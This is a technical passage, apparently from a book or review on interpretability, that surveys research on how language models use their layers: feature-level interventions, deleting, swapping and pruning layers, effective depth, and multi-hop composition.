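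Lindsey and colleagues warn that the graph may also show a chain of effects that doesn't exist in the underlying model, a problem they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. The swap from Texas to California is a useful check because it changes the real model's answer, but it can't rule out routes that the graph misses. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

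The graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it also leaves out any computation that changes them. In the French version of the antonym task, the features for opposites influence the answer partly by changing these weights. The researchers describe this as a concrete counterexample to their own method.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and a prompt with a few clear steps is probably easier to trace than one whose answer depends on many weak associations. They reasonably present the examples as proof that particular mechanisms exist, but the examples can't show that most of the model's computation takes the same form.

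### Features that depend on the dictionary

A graph can be no better than the features it connects, and two dictionaries trained on the same model may divide its hidden states differently. Cho and colleagues tested how much this matters with features for single tokens, the simplest case, because the token itself shows what the feature should do. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, they replaced the hidden state h with

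h − fᵢwᵢ

and measured how much the model's score for the feature's token changed. They compared each result with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of those layers, removing the single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the other features. The single-token features therefore correspond to something the models use, and aren't merely patterns the autoencoder found.

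Their importance varied with depth, but the pattern differed between models. With one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the score fell by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell most at layer 1, by 1.83, and by between 0.11 and 0.56 in layers 25 to 30.

In the Gemma models, removing a feature from an early layer disrupted the logit-lens readings of later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing one from a late layer. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features anchor the layers that follow. Part of the difference may arise because the total covers more layers when the feature is removed early. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it on average, and a layer in the last quarter has about 3. The readings would also change if the residual stream carried the feature forward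 without any later layer using it. The result is therefore compatible with later features depending on earlier ones, but doesn't establish that they do.

The effects also depended on the dictionary. Both dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have a feature at layer 22 for the token "al", as in "et al." Removing it lowered the token's score by 0.38 with one dictionary and by 2.72 with the other. Removing a feature affected roughly the same number of later layers with both dictionaries 93 percent of the time for tokens from code and mathematics, but only 29 percent of the time for function words. Cho and colleagues argue that more abstract features may vary at least as much as these simplest ones, but they did not test this.

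The labels are also interpretations. A language model had labelled one of the "al" features "the word et" and the other "et al. citation abbreviation". Among the single-token features of GPT-2 Small, only 64 percent of the automatic labels contained the token that activated the feature most strongly. Abstract labels are harder to check. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) searched two Gemma 3 models for features that matched human ratings of words on dimensions such as emotion and social content. For most dimensions, the best features correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Amplifying the best "social" feature made the smaller model list more social properties of a concept, but some of the features also responded to words outside their supposed category.

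An intervention can test a label if the researcher chooses the label beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. If the features labelled "Texas" had represented cowboys or hot weather instead, replacing them with California's would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

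## Removing, swapping and skipping layers

A cruder experiment than replacing a few features is to delete a whole layer, or run the layers in a different order, and measure how much the output changes. If each layer wrote its output in a new code that only the next layer could use, either change should ruin the model. Removing any one layer from the plain 15-layer image network described earlier does reduce it to guessing.

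The prediction is less clear for a transformer, even one that builds concepts in layers. Deleting the first layer of the "river bank" model removes the landform neuron's input, and the probability of "eroded" falls from 73 to 12 percent. Deleting the second layer or swapping the two lowers it only to 60 percent. In the swapped model, the landform neuron runs first and outputs 0, and the other layer then adds water and riverbank as usual. "Eroded" remains the top prediction even though the model no longer computes landform from riverbank. A model can therefore keep its top prediction after a swap and still depend on layered computation for part of its answer.

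### One layer at a time

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in language models without retraining them. The 2025 revision covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To delete a layer, they set its output to zero, so the residual stream passed through unchanged. To swap two adjacent layers, they ran layer ℓ + 1 before layer ℓ. They compared the modified model's next-token predictions with the original's on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

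The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The detailed measurements are for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, but all 16 models showed a similar pattern on three benchmarks.

That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. After either change, the model spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a single wrong one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

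Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. They say the layer converts embeddings into the form that the rest of the stack uses, and that it depends only on the current token. Theilatter claim is too strong for GPT-2, since Kamoda and colleagues found that its first attention step already favours the earlier pieces of a word. In Llama-3-8B, the first layer's MLP creates the huge first-token vector behind the attention sinks, so deleting that layer would probably remove the sinks too. The collapse after deleting the first layer shows that later layers need its output, but doesn't show that this output is the first step in a hierarchy of abstraction.

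Lad and colleagues also examined the outputs of swapped layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Attention and MLP components mostly still produced vectors similar to those from their original place. Before the midpoint of the stack, however, an MLP moved one place earlier produced a vector even closer to what the displaced MLP would have produced there. After the midpoint, the outputs of neighbouring MLPs became nearly perpendicular. Neighbouring MLPs before the midpoint thus seem to do overlapping work, while later ones seem more specialized.

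### Four proposed stages

Based on these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

The first layer's sensitivity is evidence for detokenization, and so is the early layers' attention, which concentrates on the tokens just before the current one. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

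During feature engineering, the model is hypothesized to build features for meaning. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. Logit-lens predictions from those middle layers were still very uncertain, so the models appear to represent word senses before using them to choose the next token. But the probes were weak, with accuracy below 0.65 in the five models plotted together, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

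Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint, where the logit-lens predictions start to become more certain and "prediction neurons" begin to appear. If w is the vector that an MLP neuron adds to the stream and W_U is the output matrix, the product W_U w shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. Lad and colleagues suggest that many such neurons contribute to each prediction, which would explain why the model can tolerate losing one layer of them.

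In the last few layers, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP output vectors are longest. This is the evidence for residual sharpening, in which the model removes features that would add noise to its prediction. To test this, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made the final prediction more certain, and repeating layers at about 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

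Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. A single layer may belong to several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the average path. The stages support only half of the common account, because abstraction increases in the first two, while the last two turn the result into a choice of token.

### Rearranging the whole middle

Swapping neighbouring layers moves each by one place, which rarely takes it out of its stage. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes to Llama 2 7B and a 24-layer BERT. They left some layers at each end alone and altered the block between them in six ways, varying its length. The table ranks the six changes by how much they lowered benchmark scores.

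| Damage | Treatment of the middle block |
|---|---|
| 1 (most) | Replace every layer with a copy of the centre layer |
| 2 | Skip all the layers |
| 3 | Run all the layers on the same input and average the results |
| 4 | Run the layers in reverse order |
| 5 | Run the layers in random order |
| 6 (least) | Run the layers on the same input and average, three times in succession |

The comparison between skipping and reordering is the best evidence here for a shared code. Scores were higher when the layers ran in the wrong order than when they were skipped, so the layers still did useful work on inputs they had never received in training. If a layer could use only its usual input, running it in the wrong place would add noise, and skipping it would be better. Hidden states throughout the middle of the model also had high cosine similarity with one another, while those at the two ends formed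 separate groups.

Replacing each middle layer with a copy of the centre layer damages the model's performance, so the middle layers don't all compute the same function. Sun and colleagues summarize this as "uniformity (but not redundancy)". The damage is severe partly because repeated copies of one layer push the hidden states away from those that later layers normally receive.

Running the layers in parallel removes all dependence within the block. If M layers receive the same hidden state h and layer i would add F_i(h), the averaged result is

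h + (1/M) Σ F_i(h)

Performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Feeding the averaged output through the same block again improved performance, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to M, the number of layers in the block. Sun and colleagues tested this because some layers might contribute only after others had supplied the right input. But averaging also divides the summed update by M, and about M passes would restore its size. The improvement could reflect either dependence between layers or the restored update size. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help to separate these explanations.

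Layer order mattered most for GSM8K and for ARC, a set of science exam questions. In one problem about the cost of clothes, Llama 2 with parallel layers set up the right calculations but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Sun and colleagues infer that some reasoning within a single pass depends on layer order, while tasks such as choosing a plausible continuation of a sentence depend on it less.

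The pattern held for Mistral-7B but less well for Pythia-6.9B, which was more sensitive to changes in order. BERT's standard evaluation includes fine-tuning after the change, so that model could adapt to its new arrangement. When Sun and colleagues skipped the same fraction of layers in each model, the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models lost performance at a similar rate to the 7B model.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested whether newer models' predictions change more when two layers are exchanged or when one is overwritten with a copy of the other, using the KL divergence between the original and modified predictions. In every model and pair of layers tested, exchanging the layers changed the predictions no more than overwriting one did. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two effects grew during training, as one would expect if layers learned distinct functions that operate on a shared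 representation.

The choice of test can affect which layers look dispensable. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer rated safest by the exchange test raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.5 percent, while removing the layer chosen by similarity of representations raised it by 9.6 percent. Choosing layers with the exchange test was also several times safer than choosing them with the copying test in Qwen3-8B, but the two tests were equally good in Llama-3.1-8B.

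Some of Garcia's figures need checking. Garcia reports a divergence below 0.10 for all but one pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Medium, but above 2.0 for every pair that includes the last layer. The last two layers are neighbours, so these statements can't both be true.

### Why residual networks tolerate damage

The usual explanation for this robustness comes from image networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the computation of a residual network as a collection of paths. With two blocks, input y₀ and updates F₁ and F₂, the output is

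y₂ = y₀ + F₁(y₀) + F₂(y₀ + F₁(y₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, information can reach the output through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither, so there are four paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes the half that pass through it and leaves the other half intact. A plain network, which has no skip connections, has only one path, so deleting a layer breaks it.

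Veit and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly and whose performance declines gradually as members are removed. They tested a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. Removing 10 blocks left 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number, but the error was only around 20 percent, compared with 90 percent for guessing. Error also rose smoothly as they shuffled more blocks.

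Most of the training signal in this network comes from short paths, which pass through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers). More than 95 percent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the signal weakens roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), width could replace most of the depth on CIFAR-10, but not all of it. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42 percent, against 6.61 and 6.37 percent for two 110-layer networks with about the same number of parameters. An eight-layer version had an error of 7.37 percent.

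However, counting paths doesn't show how much each one contributes. When F₂ is nonlinear, F₂(y₀ + F₁(y₀)) isn't the sum of one contribution from y₀ and another from F₁(y₀). In the "river bank" model, deleting the first layer leaves two of the four paths, but the landform number disappears entirely.

Another explanation is that some layers do very little. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes another group's proposal, the "curse of depth". Most current language models normalize only the copy of the vector that each step reads, so the residual stream's variance can grow with depth until a late layer's update is small compared with the stream's vector. If the vector is 50 times as long as the update, removing the update turns the vector by at most about one degree. Such a layer can be removed with little effect even if no other layer duplicates its work or could use its output if the layers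 were reordered.

Lad and colleagues also mention self-repair, in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. Suppose the "river bank" model had an extra layer between the other two, with a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) and adds the result to the riverbank number, x₃. Normally this gives ReLU(1 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 1) = 0, so the neuron does nothing. If an experimenter deletes the first layer's MLP, x₃ is 0 and the neuron adds the missing 0.8. The final prediction doesn't change, even though the undamaged model relies on that MLP, so robustness to deletion can hide dependence between layers.

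### Pruning and the choice of benchmark

Engineers also delete layers to make models smaller and faster, which they call pruning. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks that hardly turn the hidden state. For a text's last token, they measured the angle between the vectors before and after a block of n layers:

distance = (1/π) arccos(cosine between the two vectors)

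The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They removed the block with the smallest average distance, then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the mismatch. The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers, but the last layer changed the vector too much for them to remove it.

On MMLU, accuracy stayed nearly level as the researchers removed more layers, then fell abruptly to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. It fell after they had removed about 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the first Qwen models.

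Other measures worsened earlier. After fine-tuning, next-token prediction error rose slowly and steadily with each removal, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Removing any number of layers reduced performance on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers probably store much of the knowledge and the deeper ones matter for higher-level computations such as mathematics. HellaSwag doesn't fit this division well, since Sun and colleagues treat it as a task that requires understanding meaning but little step-by-step reasoning.

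Newer models show the same gap between tasks. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing certain layers sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, while summaries of news articles mostly stayed as good as before. The critical layers differed between models and tasks, and removing some layers, including early ones in Qwen, had little effect on any of the scores.

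A damaged model has many chances to go wrong in a long answer. If a model kept 95 percent of its original next-token choices and the changes were independent, it would reproduce a 20-token answer exactly only 36 percent of the time. If it kept 72 percent, it would almost never do so. Accumulated errors could explain some of the difference between word problems and multiple-choice questions, although not every changed token is a mistake.

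Shrestha and colleagues therefore tested arithmetic without a long answer, giving the models 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checking only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle of Llama. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in code. Repetitive or rambling text was a separate problem. Without layer 24, Mistral rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its task scores did not drop.

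Retraining restored only part of the lost performance. After pruning a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the models on answers generated by the original models. Llama recovered about 90 percent of its performance on classification tasks, which include MMLU, but only 63.4 percent on tasks requiring written answers. In a more favourable test, they fine-tuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4, and Mistral's reached 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1. More training might restore more, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

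Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to factual recall. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined questions that a model could answer before pruning, both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer but still chose it from the list. For example, suppose pruning lowers the right answer's probability from 40 to 5 percent and raises that of an unlisted wrong answer to 30 percent. If the other listed options have 1 percent each, the model still chooses the right option from the list but writes the wrong answer without it. The flat MMLU curves are therefore weak evidence that the deleted layers had no part in retrieving facts.

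The arithmetic failures are better evidence that the rest of the model can't make up for the loss of particular layers. Such a layer may compute an intermediate result that later layers use, or it may write part of the answer directly into the residual stream. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases, so *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures how skipping one layer changes what each later layer computes.

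## Whether models use depth to compose intermediate results

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, by Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts, investigates whether deeper models combine more intermediate results or spread the same kind of computation over more layers. Among 132 open base models, the deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks, even when the researchers adjusted for the width of the hidden states and MLPs. This suggests that depth helps performance, but it doesn't show what the extra layers do.

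The researchers mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and repeated many of the tests on other Llama and Qwen models. They focused on mathematics because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to changes in the layers. Most of the results come from only ten GSM8K word problems.

### The size and direction of each update

For each layer, Csordás and colleagues compared the update Δ, the sum of what attention and the MLP add, with the hidden state h that enters the layer:

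relative size = ‖Δ‖ / ‖h‖

cosine = (Δ · h) / (‖Δ‖ ‖h‖)

In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size was fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

If features are orthogonal, a cosine near zero means that the layer writes something new, a negative cosine means that it erases part of what is already there, and a positive cosine means that it strengthens it. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and then mostly negative until the middle of the stack, where it turned positive at about the same point as the drop in size.

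Neither measure detects composition. In the "river bank" example, the first layer's update has a relative size of 1.13 and the second layer's 0.40, and both cosines are zero. The second update is much smaller, even though it is the one that depends on an earlier layer. A layer can also erase and write at the same time. If the hidden state is (1, 0) and the update is (−0.5, 0.5), the cosine is −0.71, which doesn't reveal that the layer wrote a new feature. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that real features probably aren't all at right angles.

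### Skipping a layer and measuring the later ones

Skipping a layer is a more direct test. Let Δ_ℓ be the update from layer ℓ in a normal run, and Δ̄_ℓ its update when the experimenter has skipped some earlier layer. The effect on layer ℓ is

change = ‖Δ_ℓ − Δ̄_ℓ‖ / ‖Δ_ℓ‖

Skipping the first layer of the "river bank" model reduces the second layer's update from 0.6 to 0, a relative change of 1. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that they would detect a layer's effect on later layers even if it occurred only occasionally.

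Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly affected later layers, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less. The late layers were still about as important for the model's predictions as the early ones, so they seem to contribute to the prediction separately instead of building on one another. Logit-lens readings also began to approach the final prediction near the middle of the model.

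In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture partly explains this. In an 80-layer model, what layer 60 writes at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the remaining 20 layers, while what layer 10 writes can reach them through 70. A result that later tokens need is therefore more useful if the model computes it early.

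The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and less pronounced in Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception, because its early layers depended little on one another's outputs at previous tokens. Around layer 40, a single layer moved most of the accumulated information to later tokens, and the earlier computations then became important. A model can thus delay much of its composition across tokens until well into its stack of layers.

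Csordás and colleagues also subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change spread any further. In scattered pairs of layers, often far apart, the later layer depended directly on the earlier one. Some pairs connected different tokens, as induction heads do. The models therefore build on intermediate results in places, but the experiment doesn't show whether they build longer chains for harder problems.

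### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model that solves a problem step by step within one pass should need more layers for a problem with more steps. The numbers used in later steps should also matter until later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state and measured how much the model's answer changed. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, including the numbers used in later steps, which mattered no longer than the others. The result for a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, was less clear, but the second half of the model again had little effect.

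For a larger comparison, they calculated a depth score:

depth score = Σ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on the processing of later tokens. The score rises if the later layers become more important. They used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score didn't increase with difficulty or with the number of hops.

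This is evidence against a large shift towards later layers, but the test could miss a small one. In the theoretical constructions discussed earlier, each layer can double the number of lookups covered, so going from two hops to four could take just one more layer. Twenty examples may not be enough to detect such a difference in a deep model. The score also includes only effects on later tokens, so if the upper layers combine two facts at the position where the model produces the answer, it leaves out their effect on that answer token.

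### Three definitions of effective depth

A model's effective depth is the layer after which it mostly refines its prediction. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) defines this numerically in three ways and measures it in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the 14B base model, which has 48 layers. The tasks range in difficulty from HellaSwag to AIME, a high-school mathematics contest.

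| Effective depth is the layer where | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cosine between update and hidden state turns from negative to positive | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| the overlap between their five top tokens first exceeds 0.3 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Changing the definition shifts the result by 18 layers on HellaSwag, while changing the task shifts it by at most three. Over 40 percent of the layers mainly refine the prediction under the cosine definition, compared with almost none under the overlap definition.

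Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth remains a stable fraction of total depth as models grow. On HellaSwag, the cosine definition gives fractions between 0.58 and 0.69 across the base models, but the KL definition gives a fraction that rises from 0.75 in the smallest model to 0.95 in the largest.

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The 14B version had effective depths of 26, 40 and 44 on HellaSwag, almost the same as the base model's. They infer that such models reason better because they write more, rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. Each written step becomes part of the input, so the model can use it from the first layer onwards when it produces the next token.

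They describe their measures as somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning model, the KL definition gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME and 1 on GSM8K. The two definitions based on the logit lens also inherit its weaknesses.

### Questions that require two facts

Studies of particular questions have found clearer signs of composition. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To answer by composition, a model must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder (the "bridge entity"), and then retrieve his mother's name.

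The study tested the two hops separately. The first test measured whether an indirect description of Stevie Wonder increased the model's internal recall of him. The second measured whether increasing this recall made the model use its knowledge of him more consistently. For some types of relation, over 80 percent of the prompts showed both effects. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models performed the first hop more reliably, but reliability on the second did not improve with size.

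*Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggests why the second hop is harder. It found that the lower layers identify the bridge entity and the upper layers use it to find the answer. If the model identifies the entity too late, the remaining layers may not contain the next fact it needs, even if earlier layers do.

The study tested this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model on from there. Back-patching would help the swapped "river bank" model, whose landform neuron runs too early. Copying the final hidden state back to the start gives that neuron a riverbank value of 0.8, and it outputs 0.6. In real models, back-patching often produced the right answer to questions the model had answered incorrectly. This supports the explanation, but back-patching also gives the model extra layers of processing, which might help for other reasons.

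Two-hop questions therefore provide evidence that a model can use one result to find another in a later layer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used Texas to find Austin. They also provide evidence that the order of the layers limits which results the model can combine.

### Longer chains of family relations

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains with stories about families. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The researchers generated 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to reach it without writing intermediate steps.

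In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens applied to the last token showed words for family relations becoming readable at around two thirds of the depth. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short chains of relations began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all lengths, but these models performed poorly throughout, so they may not have been composing the relations at all.

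Curth and colleagues then used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story and restored a single hidden state from the original story. They used the layers where this brought back the original answer to tell when information left the changed word's position and when it reached the last token. In longer stories, the information generally left earlier, so the models spread their processing over more layers.

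That doesn't prove the models worked through the chain one relation at a time. In the main patching test, every relation was "brother" or "sister" except the one the researchers changed, so a model could answer "uncle" because the story mentions one father among many siblings. Longer stories also contain more tokens, which may require more mixing regardless of the number of steps. When the researchers repeated the test with more varied stories, information again left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the last token earlier.

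Results were clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either adjusting all the weights or making limited changes to attention only. In the models with all weights adjusted, accuracy rose at later layers for longer chains, especially in larger models. These models lost their general language ability and performed worse on chains longer than those in training. The models with limited changes kept their language ability and handled the longer chains. In these models, the logit lens showed answers to short and long chains at similar depths, but patching showed that they also used more layers to mix information for longer chains.

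### How the results fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies average over different things. Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over every token of an answer. If a hard problem has a 100-token answer in which five tokens need a result from layer 60 and the rest need only layer 40, the average is 41, compared with 40 for an easy problem in which every token needs only layer 40. Curth and colleagues suggest that such averaging, together with loosely defined difficulty, hid the differences they found.

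The studies also use different standards for composition. Csordás and colleagues accept that models contain circuits spanning several layers, but say there is no evidence of more flexible composition, in which a mechanism sometimes produces an answer directly and sometimes passes its result to another complex mechanism. A circuit for two-hop questions can exist without meeting that standard and without using most of the upper layers.

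Gupta and colleagues found that content words became the top prediction at later layers than function words did, and they argue from this that models use more depth for harder predictions. The finding is also compatible with a fixed sequence of operations. A noun may become the top prediction later because the layer that retrieves the relevant fact comes later, even if the model needs only that one retrieval. The layer at which a word becomes the top prediction therefore doesn't show how many intermediate results the model combined to reach it.

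### Why later updates become relatively smaller

The "curse of depth" described earlier, in which the residual stream grows until late updates are small beside it, is partly a matter of geometry. Because attention and the MLP receive normalized inputs, their outputs have about the same expected length in every layer at the start of training. If each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the Pythagorean theorem gives a length of √ℓ after ℓ updates (leaving out the embedding). The relative size of the next update is then

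1 / √ℓ

This is 0.5 after 4 layers and 0.125 after 64. The corresponding updates turn the vector by 27 and 7 degrees.

Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, which is used to train most models, discourages this by penalizing large weights.

Geometry alone can't explain the sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, because under the formula the relative size falls only from 0.160 to 0.156 between 39 and 41 layers. Training must have contributed to the drop. Even a small update can have a large effect if a later layer takes its input from the direction of the update.

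Changing the normalization could give late layers more influence, but it would make results from much earlier layers harder to use. The original transformer normalized the sum after each addition, which stops the vector from growing. If a vector of length 1 receives a perpendicular update of length 1, the sum has length √2, and normalization divides both parts by √2. New updates keep the same relative size, but old ones shrink at every step. Unless training compensated, 64 such steps would shrink the original embedding to less than a billionth of its size. Letting later updates grow in proportion to the stream would produce the same ratios, and so the same trade-off.

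*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar inefficiency in 26 protein models from seven model families. Some layers often did most of the computation that mattered for downstream tasks, while the others mainly made small refinements. The models were trained on several objectives, including filling in masked parts of a sequence, so left-to-right prediction of text can't be the only cause.

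### What a deeper model adds

To see whether a deeper model computes anything new, Csordás and colleagues compared the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer 14B version. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If the larger model had repeated the smaller one's steps and then added new ones, the best matches would have been between layers with the same number.

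They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But they compared only one pair of models and measured error relative to the length of the whole hidden state. A new feature that accounts for 1 percent of the squared length would barely affect this error, even if the model needed it to solve hard problems.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, approached the same issue by examining how loss, or prediction error, depends on depth. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which other researchers had trained to study how performance depends on size. The formula separates the effects of width, training data and depth. The part of the loss due to limited depth was roughly proportional to 1/L^1.2, where L is the number of layers and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.3,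 so doubling the depth roughly halves that part.

Averaging across layers would make the loss fall in inverse proportion to depth. If each of L layers makes an estimate with an independent error of variance σ², the error of the averaged estimate has variance σ²/L. Near the best solution, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it also falls as 1/L.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by training small residual networks, without attention, to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers had the same weights, the network's hidden states followed a smooth path, and the loss eventually fell as about 1/L³ as the imitating networks became deeper. When the layers had independent random weights, the loss fell as about 1/L. The updates of neighbouring layers in this second case also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, as they do in the language models. Liu and colleagues conclude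 that most layers probably work like an ensemble, but acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling.

They also found that the representations of almost all tokens in Pythia-410M kept changing by similar amounts through the middle layers. They treat this as evidence against composition, arguing that the representations of simple inputs would stop changing early if each layer added a higher level of abstraction. But a model could finish composing a simple representation early and use the remaining layers to refine it.

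Their own account allows for composition between groups of layers. In an experiment on Pythia-12B, they corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location and restored single hidden states until the model again predicted "Seattle". Two groups of layers were important. The earlier group retrieved information about the landmark, and the later one extracted the city. Each group contained many layers, and no single layer performed the whole step. On this view, a deeper model may spread each step over more layers without performing more steps.

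### Training models to reuse their layers

Training can change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic and inspected four examples by hand. Unlike the pretrained models, these used more layers for later steps in a calculation. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to use its layers in sequence, although four examples are too few to establish how consistently it does so. Fine-tuning the larger Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems had little effect, and only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

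The researchers also tested MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly. A fact or operation learned for one step is therefore available again at later steps, which addresses the problem that back-patching revealed. MoEUT used more of its depth for later steps than the standard transformer did, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. With this training, MoEUT was more accurate than the standard transformer on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training (63 versus 48 percent). When the models also had to predict the questions, MoEUT was less accurate (36 versus 41 percent).

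Repeating layers doesn't guarantee that each repetition does useful work. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examined two looped language models and found that distinct iterations contributed almost nothing. Both models had received far less training than is usual today, so useful iterations might emerge with more training. The study proposes training the same architecture twice on identical data, once with a fixed number of loops and once with a varying number, to test whether the training schedule matters.

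Another approach gives the model extra steps between the question and the answer without making it write text. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied such a method, CODI. During training, the model learns both to write out a chain of reasoning and to replace that chain with a fixed number of vectors. They used a three-layer transformer with six of these vectors and gave it calculations of the form

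sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. Each result is an input to the next step, and the experimenter knows all the correct intermediate values.

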